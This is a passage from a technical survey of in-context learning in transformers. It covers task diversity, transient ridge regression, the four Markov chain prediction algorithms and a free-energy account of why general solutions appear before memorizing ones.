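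The measure of alignment also predicted the errors of a two-layer softmax transformer at d = 20, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A simpler comparison of the two covariance matrices reached 0.96, so most of the predictive power comes from the basic idea of alignment. The formula also implies that, for small pools, training on tasks more concentrated in a few directions than the test tasks can give a lower error than training on the test distribution, although this advantage weakens as M grows. Letey and colleagues point to a generalized form of the diversity transition for structured tasks but leave exploring it to future work.

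### Beyond the number of tasks

*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) varies the distribution of training tasks rather than their number, M. Each sequence has a new regression vector, so the supply of tasks is unlimited. The vectors come either from a mixture of low-dimensional subspaces that share some directions or, for comparison, from a single distribution covering the same overall space. For a GPT-2 model with d = 15 and a 12-dimensional task space, the mixture shortened the plateau in training loss before it drops. The paper's analysis of linear attention attributes the plateau to the shared directions, which the model learns first before quickly learning the rest. The trained model also generalized to new vectors anywhere in the span of the training subspaces, even in regions where no training vector could fall, but not outside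 that span. This agrees with the geometric explanation of the M = d transition, in which the directions covered by the training tasks matter more than the number of tasks.

Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, again use a finite pool of tasks, but with nonlinear targets. In a single-index task, y is a fixed nonlinear function of x's projection onto one direction, and each task has its own direction. They compare a "kernel learner", which applies a fixed nonlinear map to the inputs before linear attention, with a "feature learner", which applies linear attention to the raw inputs and then a learned nonlinear function. They calculated the squared error of both on tasks from the pool and on new tasks, using a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, and the predictions closely matched their numerical experiments. The feature learner typically reached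 a low error with fewer training sequences, but the kernel learner could do better on training tasks when the pool was small and training data plentiful. In this theory, the number of tasks M scales with the input dimension for the feature learner and with the number of nonlinear features for the kernel learner. At d = 20, a kernel learner that uses all their first- and second-degree features has 229 of them, so the same ratio of tasks to features requires about eleven times as many tasks as for the feature learner.

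## Ridge regression that appears and then fades

Raventós and colleagues located the diversity threshold mainly by comparing networks at the end of training. But many networks that end up behaving like dMMSE are close to ridge regression for part of their training, which is visible only in a record of the whole run.

### The first sighting

In 2023, Panwar and colleagues trained transformers on families of nonlinear functions. Each family used ten of the 55 squares and pairwise products of ten input variables, with new random coefficients for every sequence. The training pools held between 10 and 5,000 of the roughly 29 billion possible families. For some pool sizes, the network first learned a method that worked on any family and later lost it, which the researchers called "forgetting".

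They then studied linear regression, where the effect was clearest. They copied the base setup of Raventós and colleagues and trained one network for each power of two from M = 2 to M = 2²⁰. All did well on their training tasks, but their out-of-distribution loss followed four patterns.

| M | Out-of-distribution loss during training | Closest predictor at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | never improves on its starting value | dMMSE |
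| 16 to 64 | falls, stays above the in-distribution loss, then rises | dMMSE |
| 128 to 2,048 | falls until it equals the in-distribution loss, then rises | between dMMSE and ridge |
| 4,096 and above | equals the in-distribution loss throughout | ridge |

In the third row, the two losses are equal at the lowest point, so the network does no better there on its training tasks than on new ones. Panwar and colleagues found that for M = 256, the network's loss on new tasks at the lowest point matched ridge's at every context length. That would be hard to achieve without computing something close to ridge, though an average loss alone could match by coincidence. In the second row, with 16 to 64 tasks, the network never matches ridge, so the solution that fades is only a partial version of it.

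The boundary of 4,096 tasks looks inconsistent with the threshold of 16,384 to 32,768 that Raventós and colleagues found for the same architecture. The difference probably arises because Panwar and colleagues checked only whether a finished network's loss on new tasks matched ridge's. A network trained on 8,192 tasks can pass that test even if extra data would still move it away from ridge.

Panwar and colleagues found forgetting in models of every size they tried, for pools of 16 to 2,048 tasks. Larger models ended with a higher loss on new tasks when the pool had 256 tasks or more, but size made no consistent difference with smaller pools. At M = 128, the loss on new tasks fell and then rose at every learning rate they tried, with or without a schedule, though the size of the effect varied.

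The input dimension mattered more. Again at M = 128, Panwar and colleagues trained networks with d = 3, 8 and 16, adjusting the noise to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. The gap between the network's loss and ridge's on new tasks widened as d rose. They call the gap directly proportional to d, which three values can't establish. But the increase makes sense, since the ideal formulas for ridge and dMMSE also differ more on new tasks as d rises.

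To explain this, they guessed that the smooth Gaussian distribution of tasks is simpler for a network to learn than a long list of separate vectors.

### Twenty-four training runs

Carroll and colleagues designed their experiment to follow this change in detail, and they took the word "transient" from Singh and colleagues' work on classification. Their main transformer has two layers, four attention heads per layer and a 512-dimensional residual stream. Each sequence contains up to 16 examples in eight dimensions, with a noise variance of 0.125. They trained the model for 150,000 steps on 1,024 new sequences per step, about 154 million in total.

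Carroll and colleagues trained 24 networks. For 23 of them, the number of training tasks, M, ranged from 1 to 32,768. The last was trained on a new task in every sequence, so effectively M = ∞. Each pool contained all the tasks in the smaller pools, and every network started from the same initial weights, which makes it easier to attribute a difference between two runs to the number of tasks. They saved each network's weights at 2,203 checkpoints during training and measured the loss at each checkpoint on 512 sequences from new tasks.

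With one, two or four tasks, the loss on new tasks was lowest within the first 40 steps, and the networks went straight to dMMSE. With six or eight tasks, the loss dipped partially. With 16 to 128 tasks, it fell towards ridge's level and then climbed to dMMSE's. With 182 and 256 tasks, it climbed only part of the way. With 362 or more tasks, the networks behaved approximately like ridge at the end of training.

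For a selection of these runs, the table gives the step at which the loss on new tasks was lowest. The learning rate rose linearly over the first 50,000 steps and then stayed constant. The third column gives the learning rate at the step with the lowest loss, as a share of its maximum.

| M | Step of lowest out-of-distribution loss | Learning rate at that step | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,860 | 4% | rises to dMMSE after a partial dip |
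| 16 | 2,570 | 5% | rises to dMMSE |
| 32 | 3,180 | 6% | rises to dMMSE |
| 64 | 9,200 | 18% | rises to dMMSE |
| 128 | 14,700 | 29% | rises to dMMSE |
| 256 | 29,700 | 59% | rises part of the way |
| 362 | 28,300 | 57% | stays near ridge |
| 724 | 39,900 | 80% | stays near ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | 100% | stays near ridge |
| 32,768 | 150,000 | 100% | stays near ridge |

The lowest point generally comes later as M grows, but unevenly. It moves from step 2,570 to step 3,300 as M goes from 16 to 46, and then to step 9,200 at M = 64. Carroll and colleagues read these steps off smoothed loss curves, so they are approximate.

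The rows near the threshold are less clear-cut than their labels. At M = 362 and M = 724 the finished networks were close to ridge, but their loss on new tasks was lowest before step 40,000 and at least slightly higher for the remaining 110,000 steps or more. This could be a small, incomplete departure from ridge or only noise in a nearly flat curve. From M = 1,024 upwards the loss was lowest after about step 138,000, as expected if the networks kept improving on new tasks.

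Training loss was still falling very slowly for the networks at M = 182 and M = 256 when the runs ended, whereas all the others had converged. These networks were between ridge and dMMSE and may still have been moving toward dMMSE, so longer runs might have moved the threshold up a little.

Carroll and colleagues' threshold, between 256 and 362 tasks, is far below both figures from the eight-layer model. Their networks are shallower and wider, the noise is lower and the learning rate does not decay, so it isn't possible to tell from these experiments which difference matters. The number of tasks at which ridge fades evidently depends on the network and training procedure. The order is much more stable, since ridge comes before dMMSE in all of these experiments where both appear.

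### Mapping the runs

The loss on new tasks reduces a network's behavior to one number and doesn't directly measure how the network handles its training tasks. A network could in principle behave like dMMSE on those tasks from the start while its answers on new tasks changed for some other reason. To check for this, Carroll and colleagues adapted joint trajectory principal component analysis, a technique from molecular biology and neuroscience.

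Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a cloud of points in a space with many dimensions and finds the directions along which the points vary most. The first component is the direction with the most variation, the second is the direction with the most remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two components gives a flat map of the cloud. Carroll and colleagues built their map as follows:

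1. They generated 512 sequences from one regression vector, the single task in the M = 1 pool. Because the pools are nested, every network with a finite pool had trained on this task.
2. At each checkpoint of each run, they recorded the network's 16 predictions on every sequence. This gives 512 × 16 = 8,192 numbers, which form one point in a space of 8,192 dimensions.
3. They stacked the points from all runs as rows of a single matrix, with more than 50,000 rows, and applied PCA to the whole matrix. The analysis is "joint" because all the runs share the same components and can appear on one map.
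4. They projected each point onto the leading components. A training run then becomes a curve, the trajectory, which starts at the same place for every network.
5. They calculated what ridge and the dMMSE predictor for each M would answer on the same 512 sequences, and projected those answers onto the same components. These are fixed landmarks.

The PCA uses only the networks' outputs, so its components don't have to separate ridge from dMMSE. The first component correlates strongly with the loss on the 512 sequences, so it mostly measures how far training has progressed. The second correlates with the difference between dMMSE and ridge. Along the second component, the dMMSE landmarks for different M spread out from the ridge landmark and approach it as M grows, as the formulas predict.

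On this map, networks trained on few tasks move directly to their dMMSE landmark. As M increases, the curves bend further towards ridge before turning back to dMMSE. Above the threshold they go to ridge and stay there. The map mainly adds to the loss curves by showing that networks between these extremes pass through ridge-like behavior even on sequences from a training task, where dMMSE would give a lower loss.

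The curves of the second component over time also turn at about the steps where the loss on new tasks is lowest. The PCA uses sequences from a training task, while the loss is measured on new tasks, so their agreement makes it likely that both reflect the same change inside the network.

To see which predictions produce the effect, Carroll and colleagues measured how much each component depends on each position in the sequence. The third, fourth and fifth predictions, made after two to four examples, contribute most to the second component. The first two predictions contribute most to the third component, and the later ones to the fourth. This fits the ideal formulas, which also differ most early in the context. The change would be much harder to see from only the last prediction of each sequence.

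However, the first two components hold only 27.5% of the variance in the networks' outputs, so two networks that look close on the map may still give quite different outputs. For instance, the M = 128 network retreats much more sharply in the plane of the second and fourth components than on the main map. The claim that a network is near ridge therefore relies on its loss as well as its position on the map.

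### Could the turn be an artifact?

PCA can create a turning point in time-series data that has none. Take a random walk in a space with many dimensions, in which each step goes in a random direction. Over the course of the walk, its first component traces half a cosine wave and its second a full one. If u runs from 0 to π over the walk, the two coordinates are proportional to

cos u and cos 2u = 2cos²u − 1.

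The second coordinate is a quadratic function of the first, so the map shows a parabola. The walk seems to approach something and turn back halfway through, even though it had no target.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this, and treat the turn as meaningful only because the loss on new tasks, which involves no PCA, falls and rises at corresponding times. Their reasoning is sound, but it makes the loss curves the main evidence for transience, with the map as support. The map still provides some independent evidence, because the artifact alone would not explain why the curve's shape changes systematically with M or why the second component separates ridge from dMMSE.

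The map's shape also depends on which checkpoints are included. Carroll and colleagues combined checkpoints from every hundredth step with logarithmically spaced ones, which are denser early in training. The logarithmic checkpoints alone gave nearly the same curves, but the evenly spaced ones alone gave noticeably different curves. The number of sequences mattered much less, and the map changed little beyond 16.

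The learning rate was still rising during all the dips at M = 16 to 128, so equal numbers of steps don't represent equal amounts of training. Carroll and colleagues used the Adam optimizer, which rescales each update so that its size depends mainly on the learning rate. The M = 128 network reached its lowest loss after 5.7 times as many steps as the M = 16 network, but the ratio is about 33 if the learning rates of those steps are added up instead. Neither number is the true ratio, and a law for how the time of the dip grows with M would depend heavily on which measure was used.

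The schedule probably doesn't cause the dip itself. Every network had the same schedule, but the loss fell and rose at different steps for different M, and did neither at very small M. Panwar and colleagues also saw forgetting at M = 128 without a schedule.

Carroll and colleagues list a single random seed, and all the networks started from the same weights. This removes one source of difference between the runs, but leaves unknown how much the timing would vary with other starting weights. They repeated the experiment with three smaller two-layer networks, two with 128-dimensional residual streams (one and four heads) and one with 256 dimensions and four heads. All three showed the same fall and rise, and the threshold rose slightly with network size. All these networks have two layers, but Panwar and colleagues also found the effect in eight-layer networks.

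Every comparison with ridge is also limited because a transformer trained on squared error outputs a single number. Matching ridge therefore means matching the average of the possible answers, and doesn't show that the network tracks how uncertain that answer is, as the full Bayesian calculation would. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) uses the same eight-dimensional problem with ridge and dMMSE as baselines, but its method requires transformers that output a whole probability distribution. Applying such a test at successive checkpoints would show whether the transient solution resembles Bayesian regression in more than its average answer. Carroll and colleagues also note that they compared the networks with the ideal predictors mostly on sequences from training tasks, so the networks may depart from the formulas on other inputs.

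### A transient solution that does not generalize

The solution that fades need not be general. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained a transformer on regression vectors drawn from a cap-shaped region around a fixed direction v, with an angle of 45°, so they all pointed roughly the same way. It trained a second transformer on inputs that kept only their component along v. Early in training the two had similar losses, which suggests that the first transformer was also using only that component, even though its inputs contained the others. Later the first transformer learned to use the remaining directions.

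Here the network replaced one specialized solution with another. The evidence is weaker than for transient ridge, because it comes from comparing loss curves and nobody compared the network's individual predictions with a formula. But in both cases the network first learned a cruder predictor and then replaced it with one that was more accurate on the training tasks. For transient ridge, Carroll and colleagues attribute this order to a trade-off between loss and complexity, and they measure complexity with the local learning coefficient (LLC).

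## Four competing algorithms for Markov chains

In regression, a network moves between two predictors, ridge and dMMSE. Markov chains add a second choice, because a predictor can use either how often each state occurs in the context or how often each state follows each other state. Park and colleagues combined the two choices into four algorithms and worked out which one a transformer was closest to at each point in training.

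### Transition matrices

A Markov chain's transition matrix is the table of probabilities that defines it. The matrix has one row for each current state and one column for each next state, and every row sums to one. A chain with S states therefore has S(S − 1) free parameters, which is 2 for two states and 90 for ten.

A chain that runs for a long time usually settles into spending a fixed share of its time in each state. These shares are its stationary distribution. With two states, A and B, moves from A to B must balance moves from B to A in the long run, so the share of A times the probability of A→B equals the share of B times the probability of B→A.

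The table describes three chains with two states. The first two are the training chains in the example below, and the third is new.

| Chain | A→A | A→B | B→A | B→B | Long-run share of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky (stored) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| Alternating (stored) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| New | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The sticky and alternating chains behave very differently, but their stationary distributions are fairly close. An algorithm that only counts states needs a long context to tell them apart, while one that counts transitions needs only a few steps. Counting longer patterns would not help, because the next state depends only on the current one.

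### The four algorithms

Park and colleagues call the two basic approaches inference and retrieval. Inference works from the context alone, as ridge does, while retrieval relies on the stored training tasks, as dMMSE does. Either can use unigram statistics (counts of states) or bigram statistics (counts of moves between states).

Suppose the context has t states, x₁ to xₜ, and ends in state a. Each algorithm estimates the probability that the next state is b. Let c(b) be the number of times b occurs in the context, c(a→b) the number of transitions from a to b, and c(a→) the total number of transitions from a.

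- **Unigram inference** predicts (c(b) + 1) / (t + S). This is the add-one rule for urns, and it ignores the current state.
- **Bigram inference** predicts (c(a→b) + 1) / (c(a→) + S), which applies the add-one rule to the current state's row only.
- **Unigram retrieval** predicts Σₖ wₖTₖ(a→b), a weighted average over the M training chains, where Tₖ is the transition matrix of chain k. The weight wₖ is proportional to pₖ · πₖ(x₁) · πₖ(x₂) · … · πₖ(xₜ), where pₖ is the share of training sequences that come from chain k and πₖ is its stationary distribution.
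- **Bigram retrieval** uses the same weighted average, but wₖ is proportional to pₖ · Tₖ(x₁→x₂) · Tₖ(x₂→x₃) · … · Tₖ(xₜ₋₁→xₜ). An exact calculation would also include the probability of the first state, which hardly matters in a long context.

Unigram retrieval uses the state counts only to choose a chain. Its prediction still depends on the current state, because it reads the answer from that state's row in the stored matrices.

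Bigram retrieval, the memorizing predictor for Markov chains, has the lowest possible loss on training chains, while bigram inference, the general predictor, has the lowest possible loss on new chains. The unigram algorithms are cruder versions that ignore the order of the states. Park and colleagues also defined two other retrieval algorithms, which choose a training chain and then predict from its stationary distribution, but these contributed little in their analysis of the networks.

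### One sequence, four predictions

Suppose the training set contains the sticky and alternating chains in equal shares. The context is ABABA, and the task is to give the probability that the next state is B.

- **Unigram inference** counts three As and two Bs, so it gives B a probability of (2 + 1)/(5 + 2) ≈ 0.43.
- **Bigram inference** looks only at moves out of A. There are two, and both go to B, which gives (2 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.75.
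- **Unigram retrieval** compares the two stationary distributions. The likelihood of three As and two Bs is 0.67³ × 0.33² ≈ 0.033 for the sticky chain and 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031 for the alternating chain, so the weights are 0.51 and 0.49. The prediction is 0.51 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 0.8 ≈ 0.49.
- **Bigram retrieval** multiplies the probabilities of the four moves. This gives 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.0064 for the sticky chain and 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41 for the alternating chain, whose weight is therefore 0.98. The prediction is 0.79.

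If the sequence came from the alternating chain, the right answer is 0.80. Bigram retrieval is almost exact after four moves, while unigram retrieval gives slightly more weight to the wrong chain.

Now suppose the sequence comes from the new chain and has 100 moves: 30 from A to A, 30 from A to B, 30 from B to A and 10 from B to B. It starts and ends in A. The right answer is now 0.50.

| Algorithm | Context ABABA (right answer 0.80) | 100 moves of the new chain (right answer 0.50) |
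|---|---|---|
| Unigram inference | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Bigram inference | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Unigram retrieval | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Bigram retrieval | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Bigram retrieval does best on the stored chain and worst on the new one. The new chain moves from B to A so often that the context is about 18,000 times as likely under the alternating chain as under the sticky chain. Bigram retrieval therefore gives nearly all the weight to the alternating chain, whose transition probabilities from A don't match the new chain's.

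With ten states, bigram inference needs much more context. A sequence of 400 states visits each state about 40 times, so the algorithm estimates each row from about 40 moves. By the approximation used earlier for urns, its loss is still about 0.1 nats above that of a predictor that knows the chain. Bigram retrieval only has to identify the right chain, which by the same approximations takes about five moves for M = 64 and eight or nine for M = 2,048. It therefore keeps its advantage on the training chains even when the context is hundreds of states long.

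### The experiment

In Park and colleagues' experiment with ten-state chains, the largest training set (M = 2,048) has about 184,000 free numbers, and bigram retrieval would require the network to store all of them at least approximately. The main two-layer network had a 64-dimensional residual stream and trained on 128 sequences per step for about 108,000 steps, or 13.8 million sequences in total.

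They also drew the chains' shares of these sequences at random, from a flat Dirichlet distribution, which makes some chains much rarer than others. At M = 2,048 the average chain would supply about 6,700 sequences, but the rarest would be expected to supply only about three. The network could hardly memorize that chain, but the chain would also matter little for the training loss. Park and colleagues report that the particular shares had no interesting effect.

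To measure a network's loss, they reconstructed the transition matrix that its predictions implied. For each chain, they generated ten sequences with 400 states of context, one ending in each state, and used the network's predicted next-state probabilities for each sequence as one row of the matrix. They then computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this matrix and the true one, weighting each row by how often the chain visits the corresponding state, and averaged the result over 30 chains. They did this for both training chains and new chains.

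### Two tests of behavior

A loss curve alone can't identify an algorithm, so Park and colleagues devised a test for each of the two choices.

The first test shuffles the context. This keeps the count of each state but changes their order, so it should affect only algorithms that use bigram statistics. For example, rearranging ABABA as AABBA leaves the two unigram predictions at 0.43 and 0.49, but lowers bigram inference from 0.75 to 0.50 and bigram retrieval from 0.79 to 0.44. The score is the increase in the network's divergence from the true chain after shuffling, divided by the divergence of a predictor that always uses the stationary distribution. Park and colleagues limit it to between 0 and 1.

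The second test gives the network a sequence from a chain that was not in training and reconstructs the matrix it predicts. It then measures how far this matrix is from the nearest training chain, and how far it is from the nearest of M fresh chains drawn at random. The score is

1 − (distance to the nearest training chain) / (distance to the nearest random chain),

also limited to between 0 and 1. An inference algorithm has no preference for the training chains, so the two distances should be about equal and the score near zero. A retrieval algorithm that commits to one stored chain reproduces its matrix, which makes the first distance zero and the score 1. The random set needs the same number of chains as the training set, because a larger set is more likely to contain a close match by chance.

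This test works only with new chains. On a sequence from a training chain, an accurate inference algorithm would also produce a matrix close to that chain's, so it would look like retrieval. The paper's main text describes new chains, but the appendix mentions an average over sequences from the training distribution, so it is not entirely clear which sequences produced the published scores. Park and colleagues also compared the networks' predictions directly with the four formulas and found the same regions, so their conclusions don't depend on this test alone.

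### The phase diagram

Combining the two scores for every M and every saved checkpoint gives a map with training steps on one axis and M on the other. The map has four regions, or phases, and in each one algorithm describes the network best. The order in which a network passes through the phases depends on M.

| M | Order of the dominant algorithms |
|---|---|
| 4 | unigram inference, unigram retrieval, bigram retrieval |
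| 64 | unigram inference, bigram inference, bigram retrieval |
| 2,048 | unigram inference, bigram inference |

These sequences come from the interpolation method described below. The behavioral tests show the same broad pattern, with retrieval at small M and inference at large M, but differ on the first stage at intermediate M.

Bigram inference appears after nearly the same number of steps over a 32-fold range of M, the number of chains, whereas bigram retrieval takes longer to appear when M is larger. Park and colleagues conclude that the amount of training limits the transition to bigram inference and the number of chains limits the transition to bigram retrieval. Between about 32 and 1,024 chains, bigram inference has time to form before bigram retrieval overtakes it, so the network generalizes only for a while. At M = 2,048, bigram retrieval did not noticeably appear before training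 ended, so it might have appeared later.

During training, the loss on new chains rises, falls and rises again at M = 8, and rises and then falls at M = 16, so the pattern is not always a single fall followed by a single rise. The number of chains needed for good generalization also depends on the checkpoint. Park and colleagues put this threshold at 64 chains, using each network's best checkpoint on new chains. A threshold measured at the end of training would be higher, because some of those networks have lost the general solution by then.

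*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports a transition between memorizing the training chains and estimating transition probabilities from the context. Encoding the states as random orthogonal vectors lets a network trained on chains with one structure handle chains with a different number of states. This is a stronger test of generalization than the test on new chains, which keeps the number of states fixed.

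Park and colleagues also tested a sequence that their random chains would almost never produce, the repeating pattern 0, 1, 2. Networks in different phases continued it by always choosing the most probable next state. In the unigram inference phase, the network gave the same probabilities regardless of the last state. In the bigram inference phase, it continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. After bigram retrieval took over, accuracy fell to one third because the network followed the training chain whose transitions were most similar to the pattern's, and so generated a different sequence.

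### How the context length changes the result

The dominant algorithm also depends on context length. In a network trained on 16 chains for 26,357 steps, the loss on new chains rose as the context grew, then fell. Park and colleagues attribute the rise to bigram retrieval, which chooses a wrong training chain, and the fall to unigram inference, which takes over when there are more states to count.

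As with new urns, retrieval can get worse on a new chain as the context grows, because it moves from something close to the average of the stored chains to the nearest one, which can be a worse guess. Park and colleagues compared the two guesses for random chains. With two states, the nearest stored chain is usually the better guess. As the number of states grows, the new chain's distance to the nearest stored chain grows much faster than its distance to the average, until the average is better. Adding more stored chains changed this only mildly.

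### Interpolating between the algorithms

The phase diagram assigns one label to each checkpoint, but a network can change gradually, and its predictions near a boundary may not match any of the four formulas. Park and colleagues therefore modeled each checkpoint as a mixture. Their method, linear interpolation of algorithms, finds four weights that minimize

the average of (network's prediction − Σ wₐ × prediction of algorithm a)²

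over sequences from the training chains. The weights cannot be negative and must sum to one. These conditions stop the fit from using one algorithm's errors to cancel another's. Park and colleagues fitted the weights to 300 sequences at each checkpoint.

They then kept the weights and applied the four formulas to sequences from new chains. This predicts the network's loss on new chains from a fit that uses only its behavior on training chains.

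A small change in the weights can affect stored and new chains very differently. In the example above, suppose a network's weight on bigram inference falls from 1 to 0.7 and the remaining 0.3 goes to bigram retrieval. Its prediction for ABABA, which comes from a stored chain, improves slightly from 0.75 to 0.76, but its prediction for the new chain moves from the correct value of 0.50 to 0.59.

At M = 64, the fitted weights shift from unigram inference to bigram inference as the network learns to use the order of the states. After about 1,000 steps, the weight on bigram inference begins to decline and the weight on bigram retrieval slowly rises, because bigram retrieval has a lower loss on the training chains. The loss on training chains falls smoothly through this second change. On new chains, both the predicted loss and the network's actual loss drop suddenly when bigram inference replaces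 unigram inference, then climb as bigram retrieval replaces bigram inference.

The main networks used rotary embeddings, which make attention scores depend on the distance between two positions. The network analyzed for M = 128 instead used learned embeddings, in which training has to find a separate vector for each position. It relied on unigram retrieval for a long time before either bigram algorithm appeared. When bigram inference emerged, it changed the loss only slightly on training chains but much more on new chains. The weights again predicted both the improvement and the later decline.

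Because the method always returns weights, Park and colleagues checked whether it would find phases where there were none. They replaced the four algorithms with arbitrary ones, such as a predictor that always uses one frozen random matrix. The weights then stayed roughly constant during training, so no phases appeared. When they added the arbitrary predictors to the original four, the additions received weights near zero. The four algorithms therefore describe the network far better than these alternatives, but the alternatives are very weak competitors. A harder test would use plausible ones, such as a retrieval algorithm with imprecisely stored chains.

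The fit's error is small, about 0.001 in most places and about 0.005 near the boundaries between phases. If these are squared distances, as the objective suggests, an error of 0.005 corresponds to a distance of about 0.07 between two lists of ten probabilities, where the average probability is 0.1. The mixture therefore describes the network less accurately when it is changing between phases, which is when an accurate description would be most useful.

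Wurgaft and colleagues later used a similar mixture of only two predictors, and derived the weights from each predictor's loss and complexity instead of fitting them separately at every checkpoint. They expect that extending this to the four Markov chain algorithms would be straightforward.

### Which algorithm comes first

The paper's descriptions of the start of training don't all agree. In the summary of the behavioral tests, a network trained on an intermediate number of chains starts with retrieval, moves to inference and slowly returns to retrieval. In the interpolation at M = 64, the network starts with unigram inference. In the network with learned position embeddings, at M = 128, unigram retrieval dominates long before bigram inference appears.

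Part of the disagreement comes from real differences between the networks. Learned embeddings raised the observed threshold from 64 to 256 chains, and Park and colleagues suspect that these embeddings make it harder to form the attention pattern that both bigram algorithms need. Changing the network's width, the number of states or the encoding of the sequence also alters which phases appear.

The rest may arise because the two unigram algorithms are hard to tell apart. Gibson and colleagues reproduced the four phases in a similar two-layer transformer and found that at large M their network was close to both unigram inference and unigram retrieval, because both make nearly uniform predictions. A test that has to choose between them early in training could therefore pick either one. In their replication, unigram inference came first at essentially every M.

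In all of these accounts, a unigram algorithm comes before the bigram algorithms, and bigram retrieval replaces bigram inference where generalization is transient. The uncertainty is about the first few hundred steps in the main networks and the longer unigram stage in the network with learned embeddings. It matters more for theories of the whole sequence of algorithms than for theories of only the loss of generalization.

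### A mixture of outputs or a mixture of mechanisms?

Park and colleagues describe the algorithms as competing to control the network's behavior. The interpolation supports this description of the network's outputs, but a network whose outputs match a weighted sum of the algorithms' outputs does not necessarily contain separate algorithms.

Unigram inference adds one to each state's count. With ten possible states and a context of 400 states, this gives the same answer as a mixture with a weight of 400/410 on the observed frequencies and 10/410 on a uniform guess, but a program that adds one to each count doesn't contain either as a separate part. Similarly, a transformer could produce predictions halfway between bigram inference and bigram retrieval with one circuit that pulls its estimates toward the training chains.

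The weights can also be hard to determine when two algorithms make similar predictions. On the context ABABA, every mixture of the two bigram algorithms predicts between 0.75 and 0.79, so this sequence barely constrains their weights. Fitting many sequences together reduces the problem, but it remains when the two algorithms' predictions are close on nearly all the sequences, as with the unigram algorithms at large M.

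A weight near zero doesn't prove that an algorithm is absent, either. Park and colleagues ask whether the circuit for bigram inference survives, unused, after bigram retrieval takes over, and whether it also forms at small M without ever affecting the output. They propose disabling bigram retrieval to find out, but had no way to do it. They also expected a network with one attention head to switch between algorithms more sharply than one with 16, because it would have less room for several at once. The phase diagrams were much the same, and they suggest that one head may be able to support more than one algorithm.

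Singh et al. (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found that two competing strategies for classification shared parts of their circuits. The strategy that used the context could not emerge quickly on its own, and it appeared only because the strategy that eventually replaced it was slowly developing at the same time. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". If bigram inference and bigram retrieval also share parts, competition between independent algorithms would not fully explain why one follows the other.

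At M = 64 and M = 128, the loss predicted from the weights on new chains is also always slightly higher than the network's actual loss. The method assumes that the weights are the same for every sequence, but a network may rely less on bigram retrieval when the context doesn't resemble any training chain. Park and colleagues suggest that bigram retrieval develops on top of bigram inference, with a circuit that activates it mainly for familiar sequences. Fitting the weights separately on new chains would test for this difference directly, though it would not show whether the network contains such a circuit.

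## Why the general solution comes first: loss against complexity

At intermediate M, a network first learns a general method such as ridge regression, although the memorizing predictor would give it a lower training loss. It later switches to the memorizing predictor. If training favored only low loss, the general method would never appear, and a preference for simplicity alone would not explain why it is later replaced.

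Panwar and colleagues suggested a bias towards simplicity as a possible reason for the first step. Their own experiments show that such a bias can come from the data. They trained a transformer on ten families of functions, each made of sine and cosine waves up to a different maximum frequency. With only a few examples in the context, the network favored low frequencies, which occurred in nearly all the families, while high ones occurred in only a few. When the researchers shifted the training data towards high frequencies, the network favored those instead. They concluded that transformers add no bias of their own when they use a context. Training is a different process and could still favor simple solutions, but the evidence for that has to come from studying training itself.

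Carroll and colleagues argue that accuracy and simplicity both matter and that the balance between them shifts during training. Wurgaft and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way and express it as a formula that predicts a network's outputs.

### The odds between two solutions

Bayesian inference can compare sets of network weights in the same way that it compares tasks. Imagine a learner that, instead of adjusting one set of weights, keeps a probability for every possible set. It starts from a prior φ and updates it on n training samples. The posterior probability of a region of weight space is then proportional to

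Z = ∫ exp(−n·ℓ(w)) φ(w) dw,

where the integral runs over the region and ℓ(w) is the average loss of weights w on the samples, measured as a negative log-likelihood.

Let w* be the best weights in the region. The exponential stays close to its peak value, exp(−n·ℓ(w*)), as long as the loss of w exceeds that of w* by no more than about 1/n. So Z is roughly this peak value times the volume of weights whose loss lies within 1/n of the best. That volume shrinks as n grows. The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how fast, because the volume of weights within ε of the best loss is roughly proportional to ε to the power λ. Setting ε = 1/n gives

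−ln Z ≈ n·ℓ(w*) + λ·ln n.

This quantity is the free energy, and regions with lower free energy have higher posterior probability. Sumio Watanabe derived the formula in singular learning theory, which studies models, such as neural networks, in which many different weights can produce the same behavior.

With one weight and a loss of w², the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum extend √ε on either side of zero, so λ = 1/2. Adding a second weight that affects the loss in the same way raises λ to 1. If the second weight instead has no effect on the loss, λ stays at 1/2, and if the loss rises as the fourth power of that weight, λ is 3/4. The LLC is therefore half the number of parameters when the loss rises quadratically in every direction, and lower when it is flatter in some directions.

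Suppose now that one region contains weights that compute ridge and another contains weights that compute dMMSE. Subtracting their free energies gives

ln [P(ridge) / P(dMMSE)] ≈ (λ_dMMSE − λ_ridge)·ln n − (ℓ_ridge − ℓ_dMMSE)·n.

Ridge has a higher loss than dMMSE on the training tasks, so the loss term always favors dMMSE, and it grows in proportion to n. If ridge also has the lower LLC, the complexity term favors ridge, but it grows only with the logarithm of n. Ridge can therefore be more probable at first, and dMMSE overtakes it as n grows.

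Carroll and colleagues expected the two gaps to depend on M as follows.

| M | Loss of dMMSE compared with ridge | LLC of dMMSE compared with ridge | Expected course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | much lower | much lower | straight to dMMSE |
| Intermediate | lower | higher | towards ridge, then to dMMSE |
| High | slightly lower | much higher | to ridge, with no departure before training ends |

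### A worked crossover

Suppose ridge's loss is 0.001 nats per sample higher than dMMSE's, and dMMSE's LLC is 20 higher than ridge's. The two solutions are then equally probable when 0.001n = 20 ln n, at about n = 248,000.

| n | Loss term (favors dMMSE) | Complexity term (favors ridge) | Log-odds for ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 230 | +130 |
| 248,000 | 248 | 248 | 0 |
| 400,000 | 400 | 258 | −142 |

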